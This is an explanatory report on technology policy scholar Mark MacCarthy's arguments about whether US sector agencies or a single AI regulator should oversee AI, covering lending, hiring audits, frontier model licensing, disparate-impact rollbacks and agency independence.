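# Mark MacCarthy on AI regulation: sector agencies or a single AI regulator

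## Who is Mark MacCarthy, and what is the choice between sector agencies and a single AI regulator?

Mark MacCarthy is a technology policy scholar at Georgetown University and the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. His subjects include which part of the US government should regulate artificial intelligence. He argues that the agencies that already oversee activities such as lending and hiring should also oversee the AI that companies use in them, and that Congress should give those agencies new powers where their existing ones fall short. He added a licensing proposal in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026), which would require every frontier model to have a federal licence before it reaches the public. A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. General-purpose models, such as those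 behind ChatGPT, serve many uses in many sectors. His co-author, David Beier, is a managing director at the investment firm Bay City Capital.

### From regulator to lobbyist to scholar

MacCarthy holds a doctorate in philosophy and a master's degree in economics. According to his curriculum vitae, Brookings' *Mark MacCarthy* (2021), he began his policy career at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, where he worked from 1978 to 1981 analysing the economics of safety and health rules. He then spent seven years on the staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, covering telecommunications, broadcasting and cable for its chairman, John Dingell.

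These two jobs introduced him to two different kinds of regulator. The workplace safety agency polices one kind of harm across many industries, while the Federal Communications Commission, which dealt with the companies he covered for Dingell, supervises particular industries. Both count as sector agencies in this report, and MacCarthy later cited the communications commission as a model for new regulation.

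For most of the next three decades he worked for regulated industries. He ran government affairs for the broadcaster Capital Cities/ABC from 1988 to 1994, advised companies at the Wexler lobbying firm until 2000, and was senior vice president for public policy at Visa until 2008. From 2011 to 2019 he held the same title at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, where he advised member companies on AI ethics, privacy and competition. American Banker's *Visa Hires Lobbyist to Aid in Antitrust* reported his hiring, shortly before Visa faced the Justice Department in court, and called him a "veteran lobbyist". MacCarthy told the paper that his job was to see that the antitrust dispute "is resolved in a court of law and not at the political level."

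MacCarthy has taught at Georgetown since 1999, in recent years on AI ethics and the governance of emerging technology. His Brookings profile, *Mark MacCarthy*, lists him as a nonresident senior fellow in the Center for Technology Innovation and the author of *Regulating Digital Industries* (2023). The book proposes a new agency for social media, search and a few neighbouring industries, but he does not intend it to be an AI regulator.

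Brookings takes money from companies with a stake in these questions and discloses this below MacCarthy's articles. The note under his 2020 article, *AI needs more regulation, not less*, discloses that Microsoft supported the AI initiative that published it and that Google gave Brookings general, unrestricted support. The July 2026 article has a similar note about Google. In both notes, Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings.

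Outsiders cannot check that assurance, but they can check whether MacCarthy's arguments favour donors. In 2020 he cited Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, as a convert to sector-by-sector regulation, so he and Google, a donor, agreed on the choice of regulator. The licence he proposed in 2026 would bind Google, which is some evidence of independence, though not strong, because Beier and MacCarthy also report that the AI industry had begun to converge on similar ideas.

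### One lender, two regulators

A *sector agency* is a regulator responsible for one industry or one field of law, such as consumer finance or employment discrimination. A *single AI regulator* would have authority over AI as a technology, whatever people use it for. Under the *sectoral approach*, each sector agency would regulate the uses of AI within its own area.

In *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, MacCarthy (2023) gave the example of a company that uses AI to judge whether people are creditworthy. A bank that does this might turn down an applicant with a steady income and no debts.

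Under the sectoral approach, her case belongs to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance. Its examiners would check whether the scoring follows the fair lending laws, which prohibit putting people at a disadvantage because of race, sex or another protected trait. They would also check whether the bank can tell her why it refused. The CFPB said in an April 2023 release that a lender has no defense under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if it cannot explain a refusal because its technology is too complex, opaque or new. The bureau was also looking at other ways algorithms affect borrowers. It had warned digital marketers that they could be liable when an algorithm picks which customers see a financial product, and it was working on rules against algorithmic bias in home valuations.

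In *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, MacCarthy (2023) wrote that supporters of a single AI regulator expect it to oversee transparency, risk assessments, audits and mitigation for general-purpose systems. Its staff would need great skill in machine learning but no particular knowledge of lending. If the bank had built its scoring tool on a general-purpose model from an outside developer, the regulator would start by asking the developer what it had disclosed about the model, which risks it had assessed, who had audited the work, and what it had done about the faults the auditors found.

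The two examinations can reach different results. Much of the case for sector agencies rests on problems like the bank breaking the law by feeding the model postcodes that stand in for race, which could happen even if the developer had done everything an AI agency could ask. A fault in the model itself might cause a few odd refusals at the bank, a few at an employer and a few at an insurer. Each sector agency would see only its own handful of cases, and perhaps none would notice that they had a common source, which is a good deal of the argument for a central body.

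The two kinds of agency also differ in what gives them authority over a case. If the bank dropped its AI and had a clerk score applicants with a printed points table, the consumer finance agency would keep its authority because the bank would still be lending, but the AI regulator would have none. Congress would therefore have to define AI to create an AI regulator, and a company that only just met the definition would have a reason to change its practices to avoid it.

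The two approaches overlap. Sector agencies can influence AI developers by regulating the companies that use their products. MacCarthy gives the example of New York City, which forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias, so a vendor that wants to sell there has to build a tool that can pass. Supporters of an AI agency expect it to provide technical knowledge to specialist regulators, not replace them. Both kinds of body could exist together, but the two camps disagree about whether the central one should have its own rules to enforce.

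### The American default

MacCarthy describes the sectoral approach as the policy of the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations, which regulated the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That is broadly right, although the three administrations differed a good deal in how much they wanted their agencies to do.

The Obama White House set the pattern in October 2016 with *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates federal science policy. The council wrote that when a risk is already covered by regulation, officials should start by asking whether the existing rules address it or need adapting. Its main example was transport, where the highway safety agency would revise its rules for automated cars and the aviation agency would revise its rules for drones. The council also thought that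 long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" because, in its view, the sensible near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified.

MacCarthy mistakenly says that in this document the Obama administration called broad regulation of AI research or practice inadvisable. The council was reporting the general view of commenters, from the 161 responses to its request for public comment, and they called such regulation inadvisable only "at this time". The administration did follow that approach, so MacCarthy's account of its policy is still accurate. But a provisional opinion from commenters is a weaker precedent than a settled government finding.

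The Trump administration let the agencies keep their role but told them to use it sparingly. The White House issued guidance early in 2020, and its budget office followed with a memorandum that November. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the memorandum for clients, *The Government's Momentum in Ensuring Dominance in AI Continues* (2020), reports that innovation and growth in AI were the government's top priority and that agencies had ten principles to consider when deciding whether regulation was necessary at all.

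The Biden administration kept the same agencies and pushed them to enforce the law. On 25 April 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division jointly pledged to apply their existing laws to automated systems. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said, "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books," a line MacCarthy likes to quote. (The agencies' written release has "exemption".) She meant that fraud and discriminatory refusals are illegal whatever software produces them.

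MacCarthy described the three administrations in early October 2023. At the end of that month, Biden signed an executive order that, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, instructed AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. The second Trump administration at first returned to a hands-off policy, then went further than Biden had. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) covered new federal agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By August, the Center for American Progress considered the government's framework for frontier models "voluntary" in name only, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The default MacCarthy started from still describes how the United States treats a bank's scoring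 tool, but no longer how it treats the most powerful models.

MacCarthy relies for the reasoning behind the default on *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The study convened the report's panel of seventeen experts in 2015, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone. The panel saw the attraction of a new institution that could gather expertise and set AI standards across many contexts. One of its members, the law professor Ryan Calo, had argued for a federal robotics commission in a 2014 Brookings report. But the panel's consensus was that attempts to regulate AI in general would be "misguided", because AI has no clear definition ("it isn't any one thing") and the risks differ greatly from one domain to the next.

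The second reason has held up better than the first. A wrong diagnosis and an unfair loan refusal are still different harms, and people who can recognise one can seldom recognise the other. The first reason was that AI is not any one thing, but the panel was thinking of systems that engineers had built for particular tasks, each after years of specialised work. It found no "general purpose" AI in existence. Today one model can draft a loan decision, screen a job application and write software, and a legislator who wants to regulate such models can define that class without defining AI.

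The panel had already encountered a smaller version of this problem. Developers often build software from ready-made components that have no particular application, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates the engineering of high-consequence medical software quite strictly. The panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold everyone who writes a component to medical standards in case it ends up in a medical device. But it also thought it unwise to allow unregulated components into safety-critical products, and it left the matter as a difficult tradeoff.

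### Three questions in one

People who argue about AI regulation often conflate three questions: how much the government should regulate, whether it needs new statutes to do so, and which body should enforce the rules. Answering one settles very little about the others. MacCarthy, for example, adopts the Stanford panel's view that rules should be sector-specific, but he wants a good deal more of them, while the panel was wary of calls for "more" or "stricter" regulation. The first Trump administration also chose sector agencies, yet MacCarthy's 2020 article mainly criticized its guidance.

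The lender's case helps to show that these questions are separate. In 2022 the consumer finance bureau regulated more without a new statute by reading an old law as covering a new tool. It told lenders that using an opaque algorithm did not excuse them from explaining a refusal. Congress could go further and authorise the bureau to inspect the training data and the model. Alex Engler, a Brookings colleague, suggested such powers for existing agencies, and MacCarthy urged Congress in 2023 to put the idea at the top of its agenda. That would mean more regulation and a new statute, but no new agency. Britain's government had chosen a different combination at the time. It asked existing regulators to consider common principles such as safety, fairness and redress, but did not make this a legal duty and ruled out a new AI agency.

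Khan's remark bears mostly on the second question and answers only part of it. Old laws can apply to AI without being enough. MacCarthy says existing law fails to address some harms, such as invasions of privacy and AI-driven manipulation and misinformation in political campaigns. Such harms do not by themselves show that AI needs its own regulator, because no agency can enforce a rule that Congress has not passed, and the remedy might be a privacy statute that applies whether or not the offender used AI.

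The third question takes a different form for a frontier model awaiting release than for the loan applicant. No sector agency has an obvious claim to examine the model, because nobody has yet used it to lend, hire or diagnose. Beier and MacCarthy propose that "a designated government entity" issue the licence, but they do not say which one.

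## Why did he want more regulation but no AI commission?

MacCarthy set out this position in *AI needs more regulation, not less*, a short article that Brookings published in early 2020, soon after the White House issued its guidance on AI. He praised the administration for leaving AI to sector agencies but criticised it for telling them to regulate as little as possible.

### The case against a commission

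MacCarthy argues in a single sentence that a federal AI commission enforcing one-size-fits-all rules makes no sense, because AI is "just a collection of statistical techniques" with uses throughout the economy.

A longer paper of his, published in 2019 in a Brookings series on AI and bias, helps explain what he meant. Most automated systems for judging loan or job applicants used regression, an old method of fitting a formula to past data. Machine learning does the same job without requiring the analyst to choose the relevant factors in advance. The anti-discrimination laws cover both methods, but an AI commission would have authority only over machine learning. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank warier of regulation than MacCarthy, similarly argued in 2023 that having one agency regulate all AI was as ill-advised as having one regulate all human decisions.

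This counts against uniform rules, but a single agency could write different rules for different uses, as the Food and Drug Administration does for tongue depressors and pacemakers. MacCarthy's argument therefore needs another premise, which his colleague Alex Engler supplied in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*. Engler argued that the human and algorithmic parts of a decision are inseparable. He said a central regulator would run a second system of oversight alongside the existing one, without the sector agencies' knowledge of the field, and the two systems would constantly interfere with each other. As companies automated more decisions, work would shift from the sector agencies to the central regulator. Engler's argument seems better than MacCarthy's because it does not depend on what AI is.

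### Do early rules help an industry grow?

MacCarthy disagreed with the White House about the purpose of regulation. Officials had told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". He took this to mean that they saw regulation as a burden, acceptable only as a last resort, and he said the idea that transparency or fairness might help AI grow was foreign to the whole framework. He was right that the framework emphasized limiting regulation, but that last claim goes too far. The White House put public trust first among its ten principles because it expected people's willingness to adopt AI to depend on it.

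MacCarthy cited two statutes from the 1970s as evidence that early rules can help. Credit card companies used to hold customers liable for fraudulent charges, even on lost or stolen cards. According to MacCarthy, the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 limited that liability, and the public came to trust cards more. The card networks, which could no longer pass their fraud losses on to customers, then developed one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, to spot purchases that did not fit a cardholder's habits. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave consumers rights over their credit files just as computerised credit bureaus were spreading, and it shielded the bureaus from defamation suits. The industry then "expanded rapidly", he wrote, while consumers "remained safe".

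The timing fits his argument less well than he suggests. Congress capped cardholders' liability at $50 in October 1970, in an amendment to the Truth in Lending Act, and the 1974 act dealt mainly with billing errors and disputes. Card companies began using neural networks against fraud only in the early 1990s, about two decades after the cap. His argument could still hold, because a company that has to absorb fraud losses has a lasting reason to try new methods, but the delay means that cheaper computing probably deserves a good part of the credit.

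Neither case shows that regulation caused the growth. MacCarthy gives no figures for either industry before and after its law, and no comparison with a country that lacked one. He acknowledges that the credit bureaus had begun to spread before Congress acted. The shield against defamation suits may have helped them more than any gain in public trust did. The internet, his usual example of a failure to regulate, also grew very fast. Omaar drew the opposite lesson from it because the United States never created a federal internet agency and existing regulators adapted. Consumers did not always remain safe, since the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the personal data of about 147 million people.

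The two statutes show only that Congress can impose consumer protections on a young industry without stopping its growth, but that is enough to counter the assumption that early rules must hold a technology back.

### What a hiring law would add

Hiring was his most developed example. Companies such as HireVue sold software that scored job applicants from videos. In 2019 Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which required notice, consent and explanations when employers use such software. MacCarthy thought the law was already out of date. He considered ordinary hiring clubby and thought companies were right to look for something fairer, so he did not object to the software itself. But he complained that vendors offered no validity tests or disparate-impact assessments, and that employers could reject people based on a score without explaining why.

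A validity test checks whether a score picks out traits that matter for the job. Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, from 2021 to 2025. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she describes a case where validity mattered, though it did not involve AI. A trucking company had turned down women drivers because of a test it could not show was related to driving a truck. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. The EEOC secured relief for them in 2021.

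A disparate-impact assessment checks whether a procedure that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. In hiring, the usual first step is the 80% rule from federal guidelines issued in 1978. MacCarthy (2019) explained in *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* that under this rule, a company that hires 10% of its white applicants should hire at least 8% of its Black applicants. Suppose a video tool passes 100 of 1,000 white applicants and 30 of 500 Black applicants. The tool fails because the pass rate for Black applicants, 6%, is only 60% of the 10% rate for white applicants.

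Failing does not by itself make the tool illegal. The employer can defend it by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose, and the applicant can reply that another method would serve that purpose with less harm. MacCarthy considered the search for alternatives the most important part of the exercise because it is how companies reduce the harm.

In 2020 he wrote that, outside Illinois, hiring algorithms were "devoid of consumer protections". This contradicts his earlier paper on the Algorithmic Accountability Act, in which he insisted that algorithms are not exempt from the anti-discrimination laws. The gap was that those laws prohibited discriminatory results but did not require anyone to look for them. Courts had become sceptical of disparate-impact claims, which were even harder to pursue against an algorithm, so developers had less reason to test for discrimination.

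The 2019 Brookings paper has two cases that show how much testing matters. Amazon tested an experimental tool for recruiting software engineers and found it rejected women disproportionately. The company fixed some of the causes, could not fix others, and gave up the project. The developer of a program that selected hospital patients for extra care ran no such test. The program used past health spending as a measure of need, but Black patients had received less care than equally sick white patients, so they had cost less and looked healthier. They made up 17.7% of the patients the program recommended for extra care, but would have made up 46.5% if it had been unbiased. Hospitals used this and similar programs to manage care for 200 million people before outside researchers found the problem.

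MacCarthy wanted Congress to make this kind of testing compulsory. One way was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a Democratic bill that would have required large companies to assess their high-risk automated systems under rules written by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He pointed out that the bill left the FTC to define bias, discrimination and unfairness, and to decide what companies must do about the faults they found. If an advertisement for a well-paid job was shown mostly to men, the FTC could have required the company to give women about the same chance of seeing it.

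In the Brookings paper, he suggested instead that Congress could amend each anti-discrimination statute to require assessments in the area it covers. Companies would submit them to the agency that enforces that statute and to the public. Hiring assessments would go to the EEOC and housing assessments to the housing department. The agencies could also run their own tests and, where necessary, gain new authority to obtain data from developers. That authority matters because, as Engler later noted, the EEOC cannot directly enforce the law against a vendor that builds and sells a discriminatory tool, only against the employers that use it.

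### Late rules and outright bans

MacCarthy used facial recognition to show what happens when companies rush a product to market without rules. Government tests had found discriminatory effects in the technology, but local police were using it anyway with almost no public scrutiny. Civil liberties groups urged the federal government to suspend its use, scholars called for a ban, and some states and cities passed partial bans. He thought a ban might sacrifice the technology's benefits along with its harms. But he conceded that a ban or moratorium might make sense if the only alternative was to correct mistakes afterward. Companies that want to avoid bans therefore have a reason to ask for early rules, and he noted that key firms in the industry had begun to do so.

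The argument works for people who object that the technology is inaccurate or that nobody supervises its use, but not for those who fear being tracked in public, because a more accurate system would only worry them more. The example also fits the sectoral approach badly because local police have no federal regulator comparable to the consumer finance bureau. Congress would have had to find or create one.

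### The programme of October 2023

After ChatGPT's release, Congress began to work seriously on AI. At the launch of his book, MacCarthy said lawmakers seemed to be consciously trying to avoid the mistake they had made with the internet (Brookings transcript, *Regulating Digital Industries*, 2023). He had already published a fuller programme for them that October in *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*.

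MacCarthy first considered Britain's common principles for regulators. The government had said it might later require regulators to give these principles "due regard". MacCarthy found them vague and preferred Engler's plan, which would give agencies specific powers.

Engler argued that many agencies cannot make a company keep its data and models, let alone hand them over. He proposed that Congress allow a list of agencies to subpoena data, code and models from both the developers and the users of an algorithm. An agency could then write binding rules for a whole category of software, such as programs that sort résumés. The agency would first have to show that the category posed a risk to people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services, that the agency already had authority over the decisions the software was used for, and that the software affected enough people.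 Engler suggested a threshold of perhaps 500,000 people, or a quarter of a particular group such as an occupation.

The resulting rules could require an employer to tell a job applicant that software had scored her, explain the result, let her correct wrong data and offer her some way to opt out. The agency could also require the software to be accurate, both overall and for each protected group.

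MacCarthy had two minor objections. He saw no reason why an agency that Congress had already chosen to receive these powers should also have to prove that health care, opportunity or essential services were at stake. He also objected to giving an agency authority over discrimination or privacy if that was not already part of its mission. Both objections follow from his view that an agency's existing mission should determine what it does about AI.

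Engler himself raised a more serious difficulty with his plan. Federal rules take years to write (government auditors who looked at sixteen cases in 2009 found an average of four), and an agency could not begin until a new kind of software had already reached large numbers of people. Engler called the plan "inherently retroactive". This is awkward for MacCarthy, who had said in 2020 that AI was too important for governments to wait for problems and then try to fix them. Engler thought updating every civil rights and consumer law for algorithms would be better, but he doubted that Congress would do it. MacCarthy had suggested much the same for the anti-discrimination statutes in 2019.

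The last part of the programme dealt with privacy and election harms that existing law does not reach. MacCarthy wanted Congress to legislate against these harms rather than regulate the models. He named bills that were already available but had not passed: a national privacy law, a requirement to identify who sponsors online political advertisements, and transparency rules for online platforms.

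### Is this a national policy?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Obama, thought sector agencies were not enough. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, he accepted that they would deal with particular effects of AI in their own fields, but argued that separate decisions by independent agencies do not add up to a coherent policy. The agencies also work under old laws, and the FTC's main statute dates from 1914. Wheeler wanted a specialised body that would identify a risk, bring in industry experts to help draft a code of conduct, and punish companies that broke it. He wanted its oversight to be "bespoke", so the objection to one-size-fits-all rules does not apply to his proposal. He made the case again a year later in a podcast interview with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler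 on AI Regulation*, saying that current agencies lack the right culture, structure and personnel.

MacCarthy's writings offer a partial reply to Wheeler. He agreed that old statutes were not enough and wanted Congress to pass new ones. If Congress gave every listed agency a common set of powers and asked them to apply the same principles, the results would be much less piecemeal than Wheeler feared. MacCarthy could add that a broad remit makes an agency worse at its job. At the book launch, he said that a regulator for "everything digital" would be too diffuse, and AI is at least as broad.

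This leaves open who would set priorities or settle a dispute between two agencies that wanted different things from the same vendor. Some countries may handle this without a single AI regulator. Howse (2026), in *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model*, reported that Britain had recently moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and still relied on sector regulators. Bill Gates had just called for national bodies to set AI priorities across government, because individual regulators could overlook risks that span several sectors. Such a body could answer much of Wheeler's objection and still leave enforcement to the sector agencies.

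### The agencies in late 2026

A more basic problem for the sectoral approach in the United States is that some of the agencies no longer want the powers it relies on. MacCarthy saw a mild version of this in 2019. That year the housing department charged Facebook with discrimination over its advertising algorithms, but it also proposed to protect lenders from disparate-impact claims if they used a recognised outside company's algorithm as intended. MacCarthy filed a comment setting out the proposal's weaknesses.

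The second Trump administration has gone much further. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Its lawyers reasoned that employers would feel pressure to discriminate by race if they could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent.

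The opinion covers the 1978 guidelines that the 80% rule comes from, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes. It also rejects the EEOC's requirements for validation studies, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). These were the federal standards behind both tests MacCarthy had wanted vendors to run. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

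In July the EEOC also moved to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of employers report the demographic make-up of their workforces each year (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). That month the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

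Burrows rejects the Justice Department's reasoning. She points out that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact, so an employer may keep a requirement that is truly related to the job if no less discriminatory alternative exists. MacCarthy described the same burden-shifting test in 2019. But once a developer has removed the faults in a model, any further adjustment to bring the results for different groups closer together makes the model less accurate, and MacCarthy warned that courts might treat the adjustment itself as discrimination.

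It is less clear whether the agencies still have the staff. Littler, a law firm that follows the EEOC, counted about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the 2026 fiscal year, close to the 2025 figure and part of a general decline. The decline could reflect a shortage of lawyers or a change of priorities, and the total does not show how many of the cases involved AI.

A single AI regulator would not obviously have done better, because a president who opposes disparate impact could press an AI commission to drop it too. The assessments MacCarthy proposed in 2019 would have been harder to undo because a statute would have required them, and an agency can withdraw its own guidelines but cannot repeal a statute. An administration could still decline to enforce the statute, or challenge it in court with the arguments it now makes against the guidelines.

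National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the June opinion does not change the Civil Rights Act and that private and state-law claims survive. An applicant rejected by a video tool can therefore still sue. But to win on disparate impact, she would need figures on how the tool treats people like her, and Congress has never required the vendor to compile them.

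## How did he apply the sectoral view to ChatGPT and other general-purpose models?

The sectoral approach works best when a regulator can tell what an AI system is for. A company that builds a credit-scoring tool knows that lenders will use it and can test it on past loans whose outcomes are known. The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about how it will be used. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, list uses from lending to children's stories, each with its own dangers and laws. Customers also adapt the model, which can change its behaviour so much that tests of the original don't reliably predict how the finished product will behave.

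The developer may also fall outside every sector agency's jurisdiction. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is neither a lender nor an employment agency, though general laws on deception, competition and product liability still apply to it.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend regulating uses in most cases. Rules for the model itself have to rely on features that all its uses share, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, and a regulator can learn little from these about whether a bank will treat a loan applicant fairly. MacCarthy took a similar view at his book launch in November 2023, saying that the costs and benefits of AI appear "almost entirely at the application level" (Brookings transcript).

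### Reaching developers through their customers

In May 2023, after ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, MacCarthy wrote on the website Lawfare that sector agencies typically do not regulate the providers of general-purpose systems. He said the agencies at most reach vendors through the vendors' customers, as New York City does with its rule on hiring tools.

The city explains the rule in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). Each year an independent auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and compare the rates. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is legally responsible for complying with the rule.

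The rule sets no passing score and does not require an employer to do anything about a bad result, so a vendor could keep selling a biased tool in the city as long as its customers published the figures. Any pressure to improve the tool has to come from bad publicity or separate laws against discrimination.

Enforcement has also been weak. New York State's comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department in charge. The department had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It has since agreed to make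 most of the comptroller's recommended changes.

Even with better enforcement, general-purpose models would remain a problem. The rule covers software that makes a prediction or classification, but only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to summarise applications and reads the summaries alongside everything else would probably fall outside it. Where the rule does apply, the audit covers only hiring, not the other things customers do with the model.

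### Korinek's case for an AI agency

MacCarthy's article also reported that a number of AI experts and his fellow Brookings scholar Anton Korinek took the opposing view. They wanted an agency for issues that cut across the specialised agencies' jurisdictions. Korinek had set out his version of the argument in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, after internal Facebook documents leaked in 2021. Facebook's AI system chose the posts that users were most likely to engage with, and the company knew from its own research that Instagram was associated with body-image problems among teenage girls. Korinek argued that existing regulation did not cover such effects and relied too much on fixing harm afterwards.

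He proposed an AI Control Council that would decide which advanced systems to oversee, based on criteria such as size, computing power or reach. It could then require impact assessments, conduct its own audits and order companies to reduce the risks. It would also fund research on how to make advanced systems do what their operators intend.

The council would leave existing agencies in charge of their own fields. If a self-driving car crashed, the highway safety agency would handle the case with advice from the council. The council would step in where an effect was new or crossed the boundaries between agencies. Korinek imagined a social network that showed stockbrokers gloomy posts to move the market in a way that the rules on market manipulation did not cover. In that case, the council would investigate alongside the Securities and Exchange Commission.

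MacCarthy's 2020 complaint about one-size-fits-all rules does not apply to Korinek's plan, because Korinek wanted the assessments to differ by system. Korinek's main example, Facebook, gives his plan less support because MacCarthy's digital regulator would cover it as a social media company, without any AI agency. His case is stronger for two other systems he mentioned. Someone might misuse a biomedical tool such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to create new pathogens, and GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, could produce misinformation in bulk.

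MacCarthy neither endorsed nor rejected the proposal in May 2023. He pointed out that the European Union's planned AI Board, which supporters cited as a precedent, appeared to be purely advisory, while they wanted an agency that could enforce rules. He concluded only that the digital regulator should not become the AI agency, "regardless of how that debate turns out".

That was more open than his flat rejection of an AI commission in 2020, though he gave no sign of having changed his mind. By the November launch he sounded more sceptical. He called an agency for AI as such "a red herring" and doubted that it made sense for any regulator to declare a foundation model (another term for a general-purpose model) safe for all users. But he still did not rule out government approval of models. If the role did make sense, he said, some other body could take it on, perhaps one derived from the National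 Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

### What the digital regulator would do about AI

MacCarthy's digital regulator would oversee social media, search, online marketplaces, mobile app infrastructure and advertising technology. He chose these industries because their problems with competition, privacy and harmful content are the most serious, and because people need their services to take a full part in modern life. Three examples in the Lawfare article show how far its authority over AI would extend.

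Sellers, for example, can use AI to set prices, and the software may help them collude. The digital regulator would handle collusion on an online marketplace, while cases of landlords using similar software to fix rents would remain with the antitrust authorities.

Another is advertising, where the regulator would protect users' privacy when a social network or search engine uses AI to target them. It could also require a company to show a legal basis for taking training data from online services. MacCarthy called this a potentially powerful weapon and cited Italy, where the data protection authority had barred ChatGPT until OpenAI dealt with its concerns. But the Italian authority could act directly against a general-purpose provider because its remit covers personal data in any industry. MacCarthy's regulator would have authority over listed industries, and OpenAI was not in one of them.

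His last example is AI-generated content. The Republican National Committee had recently released an advertisement with AI-made images of war and riots in a second Biden term. The digital regulator would require social media companies to assess the danger of letting such material spread on their services and to publish a plan for containing it. It would have no authority over the company whose model made the images, or over phone calls to voters that used a cloned voice.

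MacCarthy excludes AI developers because he picks industries by their problems, and AI is a technology that all of them use. A reviewer of his 2023 book found his reasons for the exclusion "difficult to follow" (Just Security's *An Optimist's Guide to Reining In Big Tech*), although it is consistent with his method. The boundary is hard to maintain now that people ask chatbots questions they once typed into a search engine. The regulator could oversee an AI-written answer on a search page but might have no authority over the same answer from a stand-alone chatbot. In *Key functions of a digital regulatory agency*, MacCarthy (2026) still excludes general-purpose providers, although he wants the law to allow for new industries as business models change.

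His argument for a single digital regulator creates a further difficulty for the sectoral view. At the launch, an aide to Senator Elizabeth Warren described a bill that would let several agencies enforce the same digital rules. MacCarthy preferred a single final decision-maker because the goals conflict. For example, letting people move their data to a rival network helps competition but can harm privacy, since they may take their friends' data with them. The developer of a general-purpose model could face similar conflicts. A fair lending agency might want it to keep data on race to test for bias, while a privacy regulator might want that data deleted.

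MacCarthy could reply that the lending rules apply to the bank, and that the developer only has to satisfy its customers. This reply works while agencies act through those customers, but it fails once several agencies make demands of the developer itself.

### Independence, capture and the Supreme Court

The digital regulator would enforce transparency rules on companies that carry political speech, so MacCarthy wanted to limit the president's control over it. His book proposed a commission with members from both parties, whom the president could remove only for cause. He expected Congress to first give the job to the FTC, because lawmakers find it hard to write new rules and create a new agency at the same time. Later the work would move to a specialised body, as telephone regulation had moved from the Interstate Commerce Commission to the Federal Communications Commission.

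Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chairman, objected at the launch that companies capture single-industry regulators more often than general ones. MacCarthy replied that they could just as easily capture a digital bureau inside the FTC. He suggested terms of perhaps ten years for commissioners and strict limits on the jobs staff could take after leaving. These measures would make it harder for companies to reward friendly officials but would do little about political pressure, which has since become the larger problem.

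On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down FTC commissioners' protection against dismissal without cause (Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026)). MacCarthy had said in 2023 that losing independent agencies would be "a huge disaster" and would force him to rethink his design. He was much calmer in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided* (2026), where he argued that presidents already controlled these commissions by choosing their chairs, who set the priorities. He would keep a five-member commission with no more than three members from one party, because majority voting would still provide some autonomy.

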